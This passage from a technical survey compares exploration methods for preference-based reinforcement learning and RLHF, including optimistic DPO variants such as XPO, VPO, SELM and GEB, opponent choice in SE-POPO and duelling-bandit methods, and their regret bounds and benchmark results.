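| PG-RLHF | Linear, or a very wide network | Small transfer error | Bradley–Terry | Steps and comparisons | Yes, tested with 22 states |
| REGIME | Linear | Learnable without rewards | Bradley–Terry | Trajectories and comparisons | Not as stated |
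| P2R | Low eluder dimension | Whatever the chosen algorithm needs | Known link from reward gaps to win rates | Interactions and comparisons | Depends on the algorithm and the reward class |
| Wu and Sun | Linear | Linear | Bradley–Terry | Regret and comparisons | Yes |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Linear | Any that ordinary reinforcement learning can solve | Bradley–Terry | Regret, or error of the final policy | Yes |
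| Chen, Jia and colleagues | Any realizable class | Low coverability, completeness | Bradley–Terry | Trajectories and comparisons together | No efficient method known |
| PROSTO | Kernel | Kernel | Bradley–Terry | Regret | In principle, in very few dimensions |

A developer who uses a neural network could test some of these assumptions. The Bradley–Terry model predicts how often A beats C from how often A beats B and B beats C, and repeated judgements can show whether the prediction holds. The developer can also cap the range of rewards, which limits the curvature constant, but the true reward may then fall outside the class. For language models, the transitions are known to be deterministic.

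Data can refute realizability but cannot confirm it. If a network predicts new judgements worse than the judge's inconsistency would explain, either the network or the preference model is wrong. Good predictions only show that the network fits the kinds of trajectories already collected, and exploration is meant to reach other kinds. Completeness is harder to test because it concerns the backup of every value function the network could represent, under every candidate reward, and one could train the network to match only a few of these backups.

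The eluder dimension of a general neural network is known to be exponentially large in some cases, because it can be that large even for a single neuron. Freezing all but the last layer makes it small, but then the true reward has to be linear in the frozen features. Coverability does not depend on the network. In a simulator with few underlying states, one can bound it by counting them, but in an unfamiliar environment the learner would need to know what every policy visits. Coverage of the best policy and PG-RLHF's transfer error are also hard to check in advance, because both depend on what the best policy visits, which the learner does not know until it has found that policy.

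## Optimism built into the preference-training objective

An optimistic learner usually needs a bound on the error of each of its estimates. Visit counts, covariance matrices and sets of functions consistent with the data can all provide one, but for a large neural network the first two require simplified features and the third is too large to search. In May 2024, three groups independently proposed building optimism into the loss that trains the language model, which removes the need to calculate uncertainty. The resulting loss is the DPO loss with one extra term.

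### From an optimistic reward to a likelihood

Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, give the clearest derivation. Their method, VPO, fits a reward r to the comparisons but favours rewards under which the best policy would do well:

minimise ℓ(r) − α · J⋆(r), where J⋆(r) = max over π of { E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }.

Here ℓ(r) is the logistic loss on the comparisons and α sets the strength of the optimism. If two rewards fit the data equally well, the learner selects the one under which the achievable value is higher.

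As it stands, this objective has no minimum. Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of reward, so the learner could raise J⋆ without limit by adding a constant to every reward. Mei and colleagues therefore pick a fixed calibration policy π_cal and require its responses to have an average reward of zero.

This requirement also removes the maximisation over policies. The DPO formula gives r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x), where π_r is the best policy for r, and J⋆(r) equals the average of β log Z(x) over prompts. Averaging the formula over the calibration policy's responses makes the left side zero, so

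J⋆(r) = −β · E_cal[ log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ].

The term log π_ref doesn't depend on the model being trained, so it drops out. Favouring a high J⋆ therefore means lowering the likelihood that the model assigns to responses from the calibration policy.

### XPO beside online DPO

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), the method of Xie and colleagues, uses the reference model for calibration. For the i-th comparison, let Δ_i be the reward gap implied by the policy, β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)]. The two objectives are:

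- online DPO: minimise −Σ log σ(Δ_i)
- XPO: minimise −Σ log σ(Δ_i) + α Σ log π(ỹ_i|x_i)

In each round, XPO samples one response from the current policy and the other, ỹ_i, from the reference model, whereas online DPO samples both from the current policy.

It may seem odd that making some sampled responses less likely counts as optimism. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A policy implies a reward gap between any two responses to a prompt, through its log-ratios to the reference model.
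2. For the optimal policy, r(x, y) − β log(π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the same number for every response y. That number is the best achievable value for the prompt.
3. The true reward of ỹ is fixed, whatever the learner believes. A policy that gives ỹ a lower likelihood therefore implies a higher best value: there must be something much better than ỹ to justify moving away from it.
4. The DPO loss resists this wherever the comparisons contradict it. The probability taken from ỹ can move at little cost only to responses about which the data leave room for hope.

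Step 2 also holds for multi-step tasks if y is the whole trajectory and the transitions are deterministic. If the transitions are random, a lucky trajectory can have a higher reward than the policy's probabilities account for, and the equality fails.

Xie and colleagues turn these steps into an exact identity, in which the shortfall of any policy π is the sum of two terms. The first is the true best value minus the best value that π implies. The second is the error in the reward gap that π implies between its own responses and the reference model's. Optimism keeps the first term from being large, so a bad policy must have a large error on its own responses. The learner samples those responses in the next round, which corrects the error.

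### What the theorem guarantees

This correction could go on for a very long time if each new policy made its mistakes somewhere new. The theorem limits it with coverability, this time for whole trajectories instead of state-action pairs:

C = min over μ of max over π and τ of [ P_π(τ) / μ(τ) ],

where μ is any single distribution over trajectories and π ranges over the policies the learner considers. For a language model, the minimum has a simple form. It is the sum over responses of the highest probability that any allowed policy gives each one, averaged over prompts.

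With two possible responses, C is at most 2, even if the reference model gives the better one only one time in 10,000, in which case the reference model's own coverage constant could be close to 10,000. If every allowed policy is a mixture of 50 fixed models, C is at most 50, however many responses exist. But if the learner considers policies that could concentrate on any one of N responses, C is about N.

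The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, and total rewards lie between 0 and R.
- The policy class Π contains the optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective.
- For every policy in Π and every trajectory, |log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ))| is at most V/β for some constant V.
- Transitions are deterministic, though the learner need not know them.

After T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy found so far then falls short of the optimum by at most order

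(V + R) · e^(2R) · √( C · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T ).

The number of rounds therefore grows as C·log|Π|/ε², and exponentially with the reward range but not with 1/β. Online DPO can need ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds to get within 1/8 of the optimum. For two responses, R = V = 1 and about 22,000 candidate policies, the XPO bound for the same accuracy is about 280,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms of T. The minimum for online DPO exceeds this bound once β falls to about 0.009, and reaches 36 billion rounds at β = 0.005.

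Without further structure, the third assumption only limits C to exp(V/β), so the exponential growth returns. The theorem is therefore useful if the policies in Π have enough in common. That is hard to check for a language model, because C depends on what every setting of the weights would produce. Amortila and colleagues cite a limit of d times the number of actions for environments with transitions linear in d features, but that limit applies to the coverability of single state-action pairs, and trajectory coverability can be much larger. Xie and colleagues expect any method based on the DPO loss to need trajectory coverability. They also have a more general theorem, with a different complexity measure, that covers small and linear environments with deterministic transitions.

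The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum of the objective in every round. The added term makes the problem non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to get harder as β shrinks, which is where exploration matters most. A short calculation shows what can go wrong. Averaged over samples, the added term changes the log-odds of each response in proportion to

π(y|x) − π_ref(y|x).

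At the start of training, the two are equal and the push is zero for every response. After that, the term amplifies whatever changes the comparisons or random noise have made. If a rare response has become slightly rarer, the term pushes its probability down further. The exact minimum may be a policy that favours this response, but gradient training can move away from that policy.

With a finite sample, the push is not exactly zero. It lowers the probability of the texts sampled from the reference model and raises that of every other text in proportion to its current probability. Much of this noise should cancel across many prompts and shared weights.

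### How VPO and SELM differ

VPO allows any fixed calibration policy π_cal and draws both responses from the current policy. Reversing the sign of the added term gives a pessimistic version for fixed datasets. For rewards that are linear in d features, Mei and colleagues prove regret of order exp(2B + B/β)·√(κdT), where B bounds the length of the weight vector and κ is the largest ratio of π_cal to π_ref. They describe this as matching the √T rate for observed rewards, but it matches only in its dependence on T. With B = 1, the exponential factor is about 160,000 at β = 0.1 and 3.6 billion at β = 0.05. A bound this large cannot show that VPO beats passive exploration at small β. In their simulations with 10 options, VPO had slightly more regret than a purely greedy learner in the first 100 rounds and less in the long run.

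SELM, by Zhang and colleagues, measures every reward relative to the reference model's average reward, which amounts to VPO with π_cal = π_ref. It replaces the reference model with the newest model after each of its three rounds. The KL penalty therefore limits how far the model moves within each round rather than overall, and the exploration term has no effect at the start of each round.

Zhang and colleagues say the added term steers the model away from responses with low implied reward. Their gradient formula gives each of the model's own responses the weight exp(−r̂/β), where r̂ is the implied reward. But this weight equals π_ref/π, so it only converts an average over the model's responses into one over the reference model's. They also prove that the term lowers the likelihood of responses from a policy that seeks low implied reward under a KL penalty. That policy is π_ref itself, so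 the theorem restates the term's definition. A later version of the paper uses Xie and colleagues' proof technique to add a regret bound of order √T for a variant closer to XPO than the variant they tested.

The early experiments show small gains. Xie and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B model for three rounds with online DPO and with XPO:

| | AlpacaEval 2.0, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Arena-Hard, round 3 |
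|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 23.27 | 23.68 | 27.33 | 24.9 |
| XPO | 22.14 | 24.65 | 29.35 | 27.2 |

XPO starts slightly behind and takes the lead only after it has collected its own data, as one would expect from exploration. (COPO's lead on Zephyr, in contrast, was largest in round 1.) However, Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift these win rates by 3 to 4 points, which is more than XPO's lead. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10, SELM's final score was 7.61 on Zephyr, against 7.46 for online DPO, and 8.25 on Llama, against 8.18. With α = 0.0001, SELM behaved almost exactly like online DPO.

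### When the bonus cancels out

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the theory behind these bonuses fails. They start from the bonus J⋆(r) and write the reward as β log(π/π_ref), without the constant β log Z. The bonus then becomes

β · log Σ π_ref(y|x) · [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = β · log 1 = 0.

With a KL penalty, the bonus has the same value for every policy, so it cannot encourage exploration. The argument extends to objectives that replace the KL penalty with another measure of distance from the reference model. For two of these, the forward KL divergence (which swaps the two policies) and the Hellinger distance, the bonus is largest when the policy equals the reference model, so it favours what the reference model already prefers.

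For example, suppose the reference model gives responses a, b and c with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and β = 1. The judge has compared a with b many times and found them equally good, but has never seen c. One policy keeps the reference probabilities, and another changes them to 0.40, 0.04 and 0.56. The ratio of a to b is 10 to 1 in both, so both fit the comparisons equally well, but the second implies that c's reward is 4.8 higher than a's.

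| Bonus | Stay at the reference | Move to c | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, no calibration | 0 | 0 | neither |
| Forward KL, no calibration | 0 | −0.76 | staying |
| Hellinger, no calibration | 1 | 0.73 | staying |
| KL, calibrated on the reference model | 0 | 0.76 | moving to c |

The last row is the bonus in XPO and SELM. If the reference model's average reward is zero, c must have a reward of about 4.8 and the other two about −0.05 for the second policy to be optimal. That policy's value is then 0.76 after the KL penalty. An optimistic learner favours this estimate of the rewards, so it will try c.

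So the objection applies to the uncalibrated bonus that the derivations start with, but not to the final objectives. Mei and colleagues themselves identify the problem of the free constant and assume calibration in their theorem. SELM subtracts the reference model's average reward before solving for the policy, and XPO's proof deals with the final objective directly. Li and colleagues concede that the three methods work as implemented and count the three bonuses as special cases of their own, but they describe the differences as adaptations and approximations, although calibration is part of the analysis in VPO and SELM.

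Li and colleagues make a stronger criticism of VPO's implementation, which they say uses rejected responses in place of samples from the calibration policy. The theorem requires these samples to come from a fixed distribution, but the responses the judge rejects depend on what the learner generated.

Contrary to another claim by Li and colleagues, the idea behind SELM's correction extends beyond the KL penalty, although its simple formula does not. If the reference model's responses have an average reward of zero, the reference model scores zero under any objective that penalizes distance from it, because its distance from itself is zero. The best policy scores at least zero, so the calibrated bonus is never negative. The bonus is zero when the reference model is already the best policy, so it can't reward staying at the reference model.

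### The general exploratory bonus

As a replacement, Li and colleagues propose the general exploratory bonus (GEB):

β · E_ref[ u · f′(u) − f(u) ],

where f is the function that defines the distance measure and u is a function of π(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) that the developer chooses. Under the KL penalty, the expression in brackets is simply u − 1, so the bonus is the average of u over the reference model's responses. They test three choices, which up to constants give bonuses of −π, 1/π and artanh(1 − π). XPO and SELM correspond to −log π.

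Their theorem gives conditions under which the bonus is "optimistic", meaning that its derivative with respect to π(y|x) falls as π_ref(y|x) rises, with π(y|x) held fixed. If u depends on π alone, the main requirement is that u decreases as π increases. The theorem does not bound regret or the number of comparisons, so its guarantee is much weaker than XPO's.

Nor does it ensure that the learner tries rare responses more often. The condition compares responses with equal current probability, whereas at the start of training a rare response has a low probability under both policies. For the three responses above, the bonuses change the log-odds at the start in these proportions:

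| Bonus | a (0.90) | b (0.09) | c (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log π (XPO, SELM) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −π | −0.074 | +0.066 | +0.008 |
| 1/π | +1.70 | −0.73 | −0.97 |
| artanh(1 − π) | −0.035 | +0.031 | +0.004 |

Unlike −log π, two of the new bonuses push probability away from the common response from the start. But 1/π pushes probability towards the common response, because one way to make the average of 1/π large is to drive a rare response's probability to zero. The 1/π bonus still meets the condition in the theorem.

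In the experiments, Li and colleagues calculate the bonus only on rejected responses, to avoid making preferred ones less likely. All three versions then lower the probability of the rejected responses. This avoids the problem with 1/π but makes the bonus hard to distinguish from a stronger penalty for losing a comparison.

They trained Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 and a Llama-3-8B model for three rounds, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as judge. The table shows results, in percent, under the KL penalty. The first two columns are win rates against the starting model on held-out prompts.

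| Method | Mistral, win rate | Llama, win rate | Llama, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 78.42 | 73.11 | 25.72 | 67.6 |
| SELM | 77.56 | 74.19 | – | – |
| XPO | 79.71 | 72.40 | – | – |
| VPO | 78.57 | 71.61 | – | – |
| GEB, −π | 81.00 | 74.34 | 28.27 | 69.2 |
| GEB, 1/π | 80.00 | 74.76 | 26.10 | 68.4 |
| GEB, artanh(1 − π) | 79.71 | 74.98 | 24.90 | 71.0 |

GEB has the highest win rate on both models, but its best version beats the best older bonus by only 1.3 points on Mistral and 0.8 on Llama. None of the three older bonuses beats online DPO by more than 1.3 points, and each falls behind it on one of the two models. The version of GEB that does best on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, gains 3.4 points there, or 17 problems, but does worse than online DPO on AlpacaEval. If results vary between seeds as much as Xie and colleagues saw, most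 of these rankings could change in a second run.

The uncalibrated bonus performed about as poorly as the theory predicts. With the Hellinger distance, it lowered the win rate from 72.69% to 71.54% on Mistral and from 71.11% to 68.17% on Llama. With forward KL, it lowered the win rate by 3.6 percentage points on Mistral but raised it by 0.6 on Llama.

The best evidence for GEB comes from harder problems. Li and colleagues took 17,000 mathematics problems and removed those that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts, which left 12,000. They then trained the model on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. The table shows how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct.

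| Method | MATH-500, % | OlympiadBench, % | AIME 2025, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.80 | 57.78 | 23.23 |
| GEB, −π | 92.80 | 64.59 | 28.23 |
| GEB, 1/π | 93.00 | 65.78 | 29.48 |
| GEB, artanh | 92.80 | 64.59 | 29.38 |

Gains of 5 to 8 points on the two harder tests fit the idea that exploration helps when the reference model rarely finds a correct answer. The three versions perform almost equally well, although their formulas push in different directions when applied to all responses. This suggests that much of the gain comes from the extra penalty on incorrect solutions, which all three share in practice. The paper does not report results for XPO or SELM on the same problems, which would have helped settle this.

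### What a likelihood measures and what a count measures

The bonus in XPO and SELM, β·KL(π_ref ‖ π), measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Unlike a visit count, it does not include the number of comparisons, so it has the same effect on a response the judge has seen a thousand times as on one it has never seen, if their probabilities are the same. Only the DPO loss distinguishes them, because it penalises overestimated rewards more heavily as comparisons accumulate.

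This changes how optimism fades. Suppose there are two responses with reference probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, β = 1, and the bonus has a total weight of 10. The learner can believe that the rare response is better by at most 5. The two are actually equally good, and the judge's votes split evenly. The belief that minimises the objective is still 5 after 2 or 4 comparisons, but it is 0 after 6. A count-based bonus would shrink gradually, from 0.71 after 2 visits to 0.5 after 4 and 0.41 after 6.

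Gradient training from the reference model would not find the optimistic belief in this example even after 2 comparisons, because a gap of 0 is a local minimum. A count-based bonus on the rare response would raise its estimated reward immediately. But in a language model, a bonus also has to affect responses the model hardly ever samples, and COPO's bonus also had a very weak effect on those.

Likelihoods have an advantage over counts when the comparisons don't connect all the responses. In the earlier example with four responses, the judge had only compared a with b and c with d, and a count-based bonus missed the uncertainty between the two pairs. The DPO loss depends only on the differences within each pair, so a learner can raise its estimates for c and d by the same amount without increasing the loss, and a calibrated bonus can favour doing so. XPO also compares each new response with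 one from the reference model, which soon connects the two pairs if the reference model gives all four responses reasonably often.

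## Lopsided comparisons, the exponential cost and the choice of opponent

XPO compares each new response with one from the reference model. As the learner improves, its response wins almost every time, whether it is the best available or merely good, so the comparisons provide little information. For the same reason, the bounds for XPO, Dueling RL and many other methods grow exponentially with the range of rewards. Since 2025, several papers have shown that a better choice of opponent, meaning the second response in the pair, can reduce this growth.

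### What a predictable result reveals

Suppose a typical response from the reference model has a reward of 0, and the learner has found two better ones, A with a reward of 8 and B with 10. Against the reference response, A loses about once in 3,000 comparisons and B about once in 22,000. If the judge compares each with the reference response 1,000 times, both will probably win every time, and then the learner can't tell which is better. But if the judge compares A with B directly, B wins 88% of the time, so the majority of five comparisons favors B more than 98% of the time.

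The logistic function is nearly flat at large reward gaps, so a big change in the gap hardly changes the win rate. Its slope at a gap of Δ is 1/(2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ)). The number of comparisons needed to measure the gap with a standard error of 0.1 is about 100 divided by this slope, which is 400 for an even match. At the largest gap, B, the slope equals the curvature constant γ, and the table shows how the number of comparisons grows with B.

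| Largest gap B | Win rate of the better response | 1/γ | Comparisons to measure this gap to within 0.1 | 1/γ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5 | 510 | 26 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 15,000 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 2.2 million | 490 million |

The proofs run into this problem when they convert win rates into rewards. The data limit the error in predicted win rates, but regret depends on the error in rewards. That error is roughly the win-rate error divided by the slope, so a proof that allows for the worst case divides by γ. The regret bound in Dueling RL therefore grows as 1/γ, and the number of comparisons needed grows as 1/γ². The regret bound of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues grows only as the square root of 1/γ. For a gap of 10, this reduces the factor in the number of comparisons from 490 million to 22,000, but the factor is still exponential in B.

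Gaps of this size are plausible. If a judge prefers a correct answer to a wrong one 99.9% of the time, the gap is 6.9. Rewards between −5 and 5 can differ by 10, so Ben Yahmed and colleagues get a factor of 22,000 for a reward limit of only 5. Always comparing the pair with the largest width can make the problem worse, because responses with very different features often have very different rewards.

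### SE-POPO: an opponent that keeps up

Xie and colleagues had left open whether any practical method could avoid the exponential factor. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, answer with a method called SE-POPO, which updates the opponent at intervals:

1. Use the reference model as the first opponent.
2. For T rounds, sample one response from the current policy and one from the opponent, ask the judge to compare them, and update the policy.
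3. Make the average of these T policies the new opponent, and repeat.

The inner loop, POPO, maximises the DPO objective plus α times

E[σ(β · m(y, y′))],

which is DEPO's bonus without the term b. It is the predicted win rate of the current policy's response y against the opponent's response y′. In XPO and VPO, the bonus keeps growing as the learner overestimates a response further. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so POPO has little to gain from raising an estimate that already implies almost certain victory.

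POPO's guarantee, like DEPO's, bounds preference regret, which is the shortfall in win rate, measured here against the opponent. For d features, the bound is of order √(dT), up to logarithmic factors and a term for the KL penalty. It does not depend on the slope γ, because the data directly limit errors in win rates. Zhang, Tang and colleagues' bound for DEPO still contains 1/γ, because the term b comes from a confidence set for the reward weights.

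Low preference regret is not enough, however. Against the reference response, giving A instead of B lowers the win rate by only 0.03 percentage points but costs 2 units of reward. The main step in the proof shows when this can't happen. Let y⋆ be the best response and R the range of rewards. If y is at most 1 better than y′, then

r(y⋆) − r(y) ≤ 20R · [P(y⋆ beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

There are three cases:

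- If y⋆ beats y′ more than 80% of the time, the win rates differ by at least 5 percentage points, because y wins at most 73%. The loss in reward is at most R, so the inequality holds.
- If y wins less than 45% of the time, the win rates again differ by at least 5 points, because y⋆ wins at least half.
- Otherwise, both reward gaps lie between −0.5 and 1.5. The slope there is at least 0.149, so converting win rates into rewards costs only a small constant.

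The conversion can therefore involve a large factor only if the reward of y exceeds that of y′ by more than 1. In that case the learner has clearly overtaken its opponent, and its policies become the next opponent. Each interval reduces the opponent's largest likely shortfall by about 1, so after about R intervals the opponent is within 1 of the best response for nearly every prompt. In the example with rewards of 0, 8 and 10, this takes about ten intervals.

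The opponent may still be too weak with a probability of order R²√(d/T), and each such failure can cost up to R. Keeping the total loss below ε requires T to be of order dR⁶/ε², and there are R intervals, so SE-POPO needs on the order of

d · R⁷ · log(N/δ) / ε²

comparisons for N candidate reward functions. With R = 10, the factor R⁷ is 10 million. In XPO's bound, the number of rounds grows as e^(4R), or about 2 × 10¹⁷. Compared with a bound that grows as 1/γ², the polynomial is smaller only when R exceeds about 6.6.

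The theorem also requires β, the coefficient of the KL penalty, to be close to zero. Suppose R = 5, ε = 0.1, and the reference model gives the best response once in 10,000 times. Ignoring constants, β must then be below about 0.0001, but the experiments use 0.1. The paper's formula for α seems to be inverted, since the proof works if α grows as √T but not if it shrinks as 1/√T.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes win probabilities are linear in known features. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this assumption if every pair of responses has its own feature, but d is then the number of pairs. Chen, Chen and colleagues extend the result to other classes using a measure similar to the eluder dimension. However, Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a proof that the ordinary eluder dimension must grow with 1/γ when rewards are linear in the features. The exponential factor may therefore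 reappear in d.

### SE-POPO in practice

The full bonus requires new responses from the policy at every update, which Chen, Chen and colleagues found too slow. They keep only the part that depends on the opponent's response,

E[σ(−β log[π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)])],

and prove that this changes little when β is small. The simplified bonus lowers the likelihood of the opponent's responses. (The corresponding term in DEPO has the opposite sign.)

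They trained a Llama-3-8B model for three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as judge. The table shows the results after the third round. The first column gives win rates on held-out prompts, judged by the same reward model.

| Method | Held-out prompts, % | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected, % | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 72.37 | 36.10 | 8.28 | 2,257 |
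| XPO | 73.01 | 38.23 | 8.21 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.33 | 40.12 | 8.39 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO leads XPO by 0.3 points on held-out prompts and 1.9 on AlpacaEval, which is within the variation between random seeds that Xie and colleagues reported. The DEPO paper gives almost identical AlpacaEval figures for all three methods, so it probably isn't an independent replication.

The experiments also leave out the interval schedule that the polynomial bound depends on. Both responses come from the current policy, so the bonus is the only difference from online DPO.

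Even SE-POPO's bonus differs little from XPO's in this setup, because both lower the likelihood of responses sampled from the current policy. At the start of a round, the slope of σ in SE-POPO's bonus is 1/4, so the bonus has the same effect as XPO's with a coefficient of αβ/4. With the chosen settings, this coefficient is 0.0025 in the first round, compared with 0.001 for XPO. The comparison is therefore largely between two strengths of the same term, both of which the researchers chose by performance on AlpacaEval.

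A separate test of opponents is more informative. Chen, Chen and colleagues ran online DPO with the second response drawn from either the current policy or the initial model. With the current policy as opponent, the average reward rose from −3.35 after the second round to −0.02 after the third. With the initial model, it rose only from −4.09 to −2.63. (The paper's table prints the two final rewards the other way round, but −0.02 matches its main results for the current-policy setup.) The win rates against the initial model were 91.2% and 89.4% respectively, so they barely reflect the difference in reward.

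### Two ways to choose the wrong opponent

Drawing both responses from the current policy keeps them closely matched, but it can fail to make the important comparison. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show this for VPO, which samples both responses from the current policy but measures optimism relative to a fixed calibration policy.

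Their example has no prompts and three responses, one good (reward 1) and two bad (reward 0). The reference model gives all three equally often, and the calibration policy mostly gives the good one. With probability 4/9, the first comparison is between bad responses, which gives no information about how the good one compares with them. VPO's bonus is largest when the best achievable reward is far above that of the calibration policy's responses. Because those are mostly the good response, the optimistic estimate gives it the lowest possible reward and gives a bad one the highest. The next policy then almost never produces the good response, and comparing the bad ones with each other can't correct the mistake.

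Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, VPO loses at least 1/2 in every round from round 2 to round ½ · exp(R/β), where R is the highest reward the learner considers possible. With R = 1, this is about 11,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 240 million at β = 0.05. An optimistic method can therefore fail for as long as passive exploration does if its bonus rewards uncertainty that its comparisons don't reduce.

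One remedy is to draw the second response from the calibration policy. XPO does this, using the reference model as the calibration policy, but the comparisons can then become lopsided. Li and Yan's second example generalises the one with rewards of 0, 8 and 10. The reference model produces A and B with probability 1/N each, and the poor response otherwise. As long as A and B are compared only with the poor response and keep winning, the most optimistic estimate gives both the highest possible reward. The learner then chooses them equally often, although B's reward is 2 higher.

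With probability at least 1/64, this continues for the smaller of N and ½ · exp(R) rounds, and the learner loses at least 0.01 in each. For N = 10,000 and R = 10, that is 10,000 rounds. The guaranteed loss is small because it has to hold for every β up to 1. At β = 0.1, the actual loss is about 0.93 per round. The exponential factor therefore reflects a real limitation of methods that use the reference model as opponent, not just a weakness of the proofs.

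### Comparing each policy with the one before

Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. They also use the current policy as the calibration policy for the next update.

This fixes the problem in both examples. If the current policy gives only the two bad responses, optimism relative to that policy favours the good one, so the next comparison is likely to be between the good response and a bad one. In the second example, successive policies use A and B equally often, so about half of the comparisons are between A and B, and the learner soon finds that B is better.

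The regret over T rounds is of order

N^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

times a polynomial in the number of responses, the reward range and log T. Here, N limits how much less often the reference model gives a clearly better response than a worse one. With N = 10,000 and β = 0.1, the factor N^β is only 2.5, whereas the second example shows that a fixed reference opponent can have regret proportional to N.

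In exchange, the regret grows slightly faster than √T. Halving the average loss takes 4.3 times as many rounds at β = 0.1 and 8 times as many at β = 1, compared with 4 times for √T. Li and Yan conjecture that some slowdown is unavoidable for any bound without an exponential factor. Without a KL penalty, their regret returns to order √T, but the bound still contains a factor of A², where A is the number of possible responses, so it is useful only when A is small.

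### Keeping the exponential factor out of the main term

Two papers from September 2026 use classes of reward functions to handle larger sets of responses. Both study duelling bandits without a KL penalty.

GINOP, the method of Ben Yahmed and colleagues, selects both responses together. It picks the pair with the largest

r̂(y) + r̂(y′) + ω(y, y′),

where r̂ is the estimated reward and ω is the largest disagreement about the reward gap between any two functions that fit the data. Suppose three responses have estimated rewards of 10, 9 and 0. If ω is 2 for the first two and 8 for the first and third, their scores are 21 and 18, so GINOP chooses the closer contest. A response paired with itself earns no bonus.

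SI-CDB, the method in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), first picks the response y with the highest estimated reward r̂. It then picks as the opponent the y′ that maximises r̂(y′) plus twice the largest amount by which the estimate could overstate y's lead over y′. This favours opponents that have a high estimated reward or might be better than estimated.

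In both papers, regret includes the shortfalls of both the first response and its opponent. If both responses are close to the best, they are also close to each other, so the comparison is nearly even and the slope is close to 1/4. A lopsided comparison can therefore happen only in a round with large regret, and the proofs limit how much regret such rounds can add.

For rewards between −B and B that are linear in d features, the two bounds are of order

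- GINOP: d√T + κd³
- SI-CDB: d√(BT) + κ²d²B²,

where κ is the inverse slope at the largest gap, 2B. The first term of each matches the best possible dependence on d and T. The second grows at most logarithmically with T but is still exponential in B. The table shows how many rounds it takes for the first term to overtake the second when d = 10, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Largest gap, 2B | GINOP | SI-CDB |
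|---|---|---|
| 2 | 910,000 | 820,000 |
| 5 | 230 million | 800 billion |
| 10 | 4.9 trillion | 3 × 10²¹ |

Ben Yahmed and colleagues' conclusion that comparisons are as efficient as observed rewards therefore applies to the very long run. The second term may overstate the regret, though. In their simulations with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than methods whose bounds contain κ in the main term. With kernel rewards, it did about as well as MR-LPF, an earlier method that also avoids this factor.

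Both theorems allow any reward class that contains the true reward, but their bounds are useful only if a modified eluder dimension is small. Zhang, Li and colleagues show that it is small for linear rewards, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues show the same for linear and kernel rewards. GINOP's version of the dimension weights each squared error in the reward gap by the slope at the true gap, so an error about a lopsided pair gets little weight. Neither result shows that the dimension is small for general neural networks.

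SI-CDB takes its dimension from earlier work by Bakhtiari and colleagues, which considers only small errors. Ben Yahmed and colleagues object that this analysis needs accurate estimates for every option but checks only the options the learner played. The number of exceptions could then grow in proportion to T. SI-CDB's proof needs accurate estimates only for the pair being compared, so the objection does not seem to apply.

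### From one step to many

The guarantees for SE-POPO, Li and Yan's method, GINOP and SI-CDB cover only one-step problems. A language model fits this setting if a complete response counts as one action, but GINOP and SI-CDB would then have to search over all possible responses. Chen, Chen and colleagues leave the analysis of individual tokens to future work.

The exponential factor is harder to avoid in longer tasks because reward gaps add up across steps. Ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1 allow a gap of 10. The bounds for Dueling RL, REGIME, P2R and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' method cover many steps but still depend on the curvature constant. XPO's bound covers many steps when transitions are deterministic, but it contains e^(2R). PbOP has a many-step bound without this factor, but it replaces the Bradley–Terry model with win probabilities that are linear in the features, so it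 doesn't remove the factor under Bradley–Terry.

The choice of opponent also matters in these tasks. As the learner improves, its wins against PG-RLHF's fixed baseline policy and P2R's single stored trajectory become more predictable. A recent policy would be a closer match, but PG-RLHF's proof and P2R's reward estimates both depend on a fixed opponent.

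## When sampling from the current policy is provably enough

The methods so far all add something to ordinary sampling, such as a bonus, a cover or a chosen opponent. Since 2025, several papers have proved that a learner with a KL penalty can do without these additions, because the penalty keeps its policy random. How much that randomness helps depends on the strength of the penalty, β, and on whether the learner is maximising the penalised objective or the reward itself.

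### Why the penalty keeps every response in play

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The optimal policy for a reward r multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and divides by Z(x). The first factor lies between 1 and exp(1/β). Z(x) is the reference model's average of that factor, so it lies in the same range. Therefore

exp(−1/β) ≤ π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp(1/β).

This holds for every candidate reward, even a badly wrong one, so a learner that always uses the optimal policy for its current estimate never reduces a response's probability to zero.

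| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
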